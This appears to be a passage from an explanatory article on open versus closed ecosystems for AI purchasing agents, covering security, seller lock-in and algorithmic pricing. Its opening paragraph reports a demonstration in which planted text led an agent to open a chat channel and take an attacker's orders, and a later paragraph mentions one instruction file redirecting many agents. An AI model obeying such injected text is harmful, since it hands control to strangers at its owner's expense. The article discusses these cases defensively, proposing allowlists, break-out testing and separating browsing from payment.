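An agent can also open a connection that its owner did not intend. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which planted text made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed list of services an agent may contact, and tests in which people play the part of the model and try to break out.

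### What closure would give up

Closure also has an economic cost. If the purchasing agent may buy only from a marketplace's approved sellers, the company might pay $14,000 for servers that an outside seller offers for $12,000. The marketplace's owner could raise its commission or exclude a competitor, and customers would find it hard to leave if their agents worked only there. Sine argues that without a shared standard, agents will work best with their makers' preferred shops and payment services. GoDaddy has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable.

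Limiting the number of sellers may also help them keep prices high. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36%, although the programs had no way to communicate directly. New sellers could undercut such prices if they were free to enter.

Openness also spreads control. On Moltbook, one file of instructions could change what tens of thousands of agents did. If agents use many independent services, a mistake or abuse by one operator affects fewer of them. ANS would allow this in principle, since any organisation may run a registration authority, but a working federation of these authorities is still a future goal.

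The purchasing company can choose a different degree of openness for each task. It could let one agent search the open web without access to money or confidential files. This agent would pass only prices, product numbers and sellers' domain names, in a fixed format, to a second agent that can pay. The second agent would buy only from sellers whose identity it had checked, through a marketplace with a cancellation period. A false price could still mislead the company, but strangers would have no direct way to give instructions to the paying agent.
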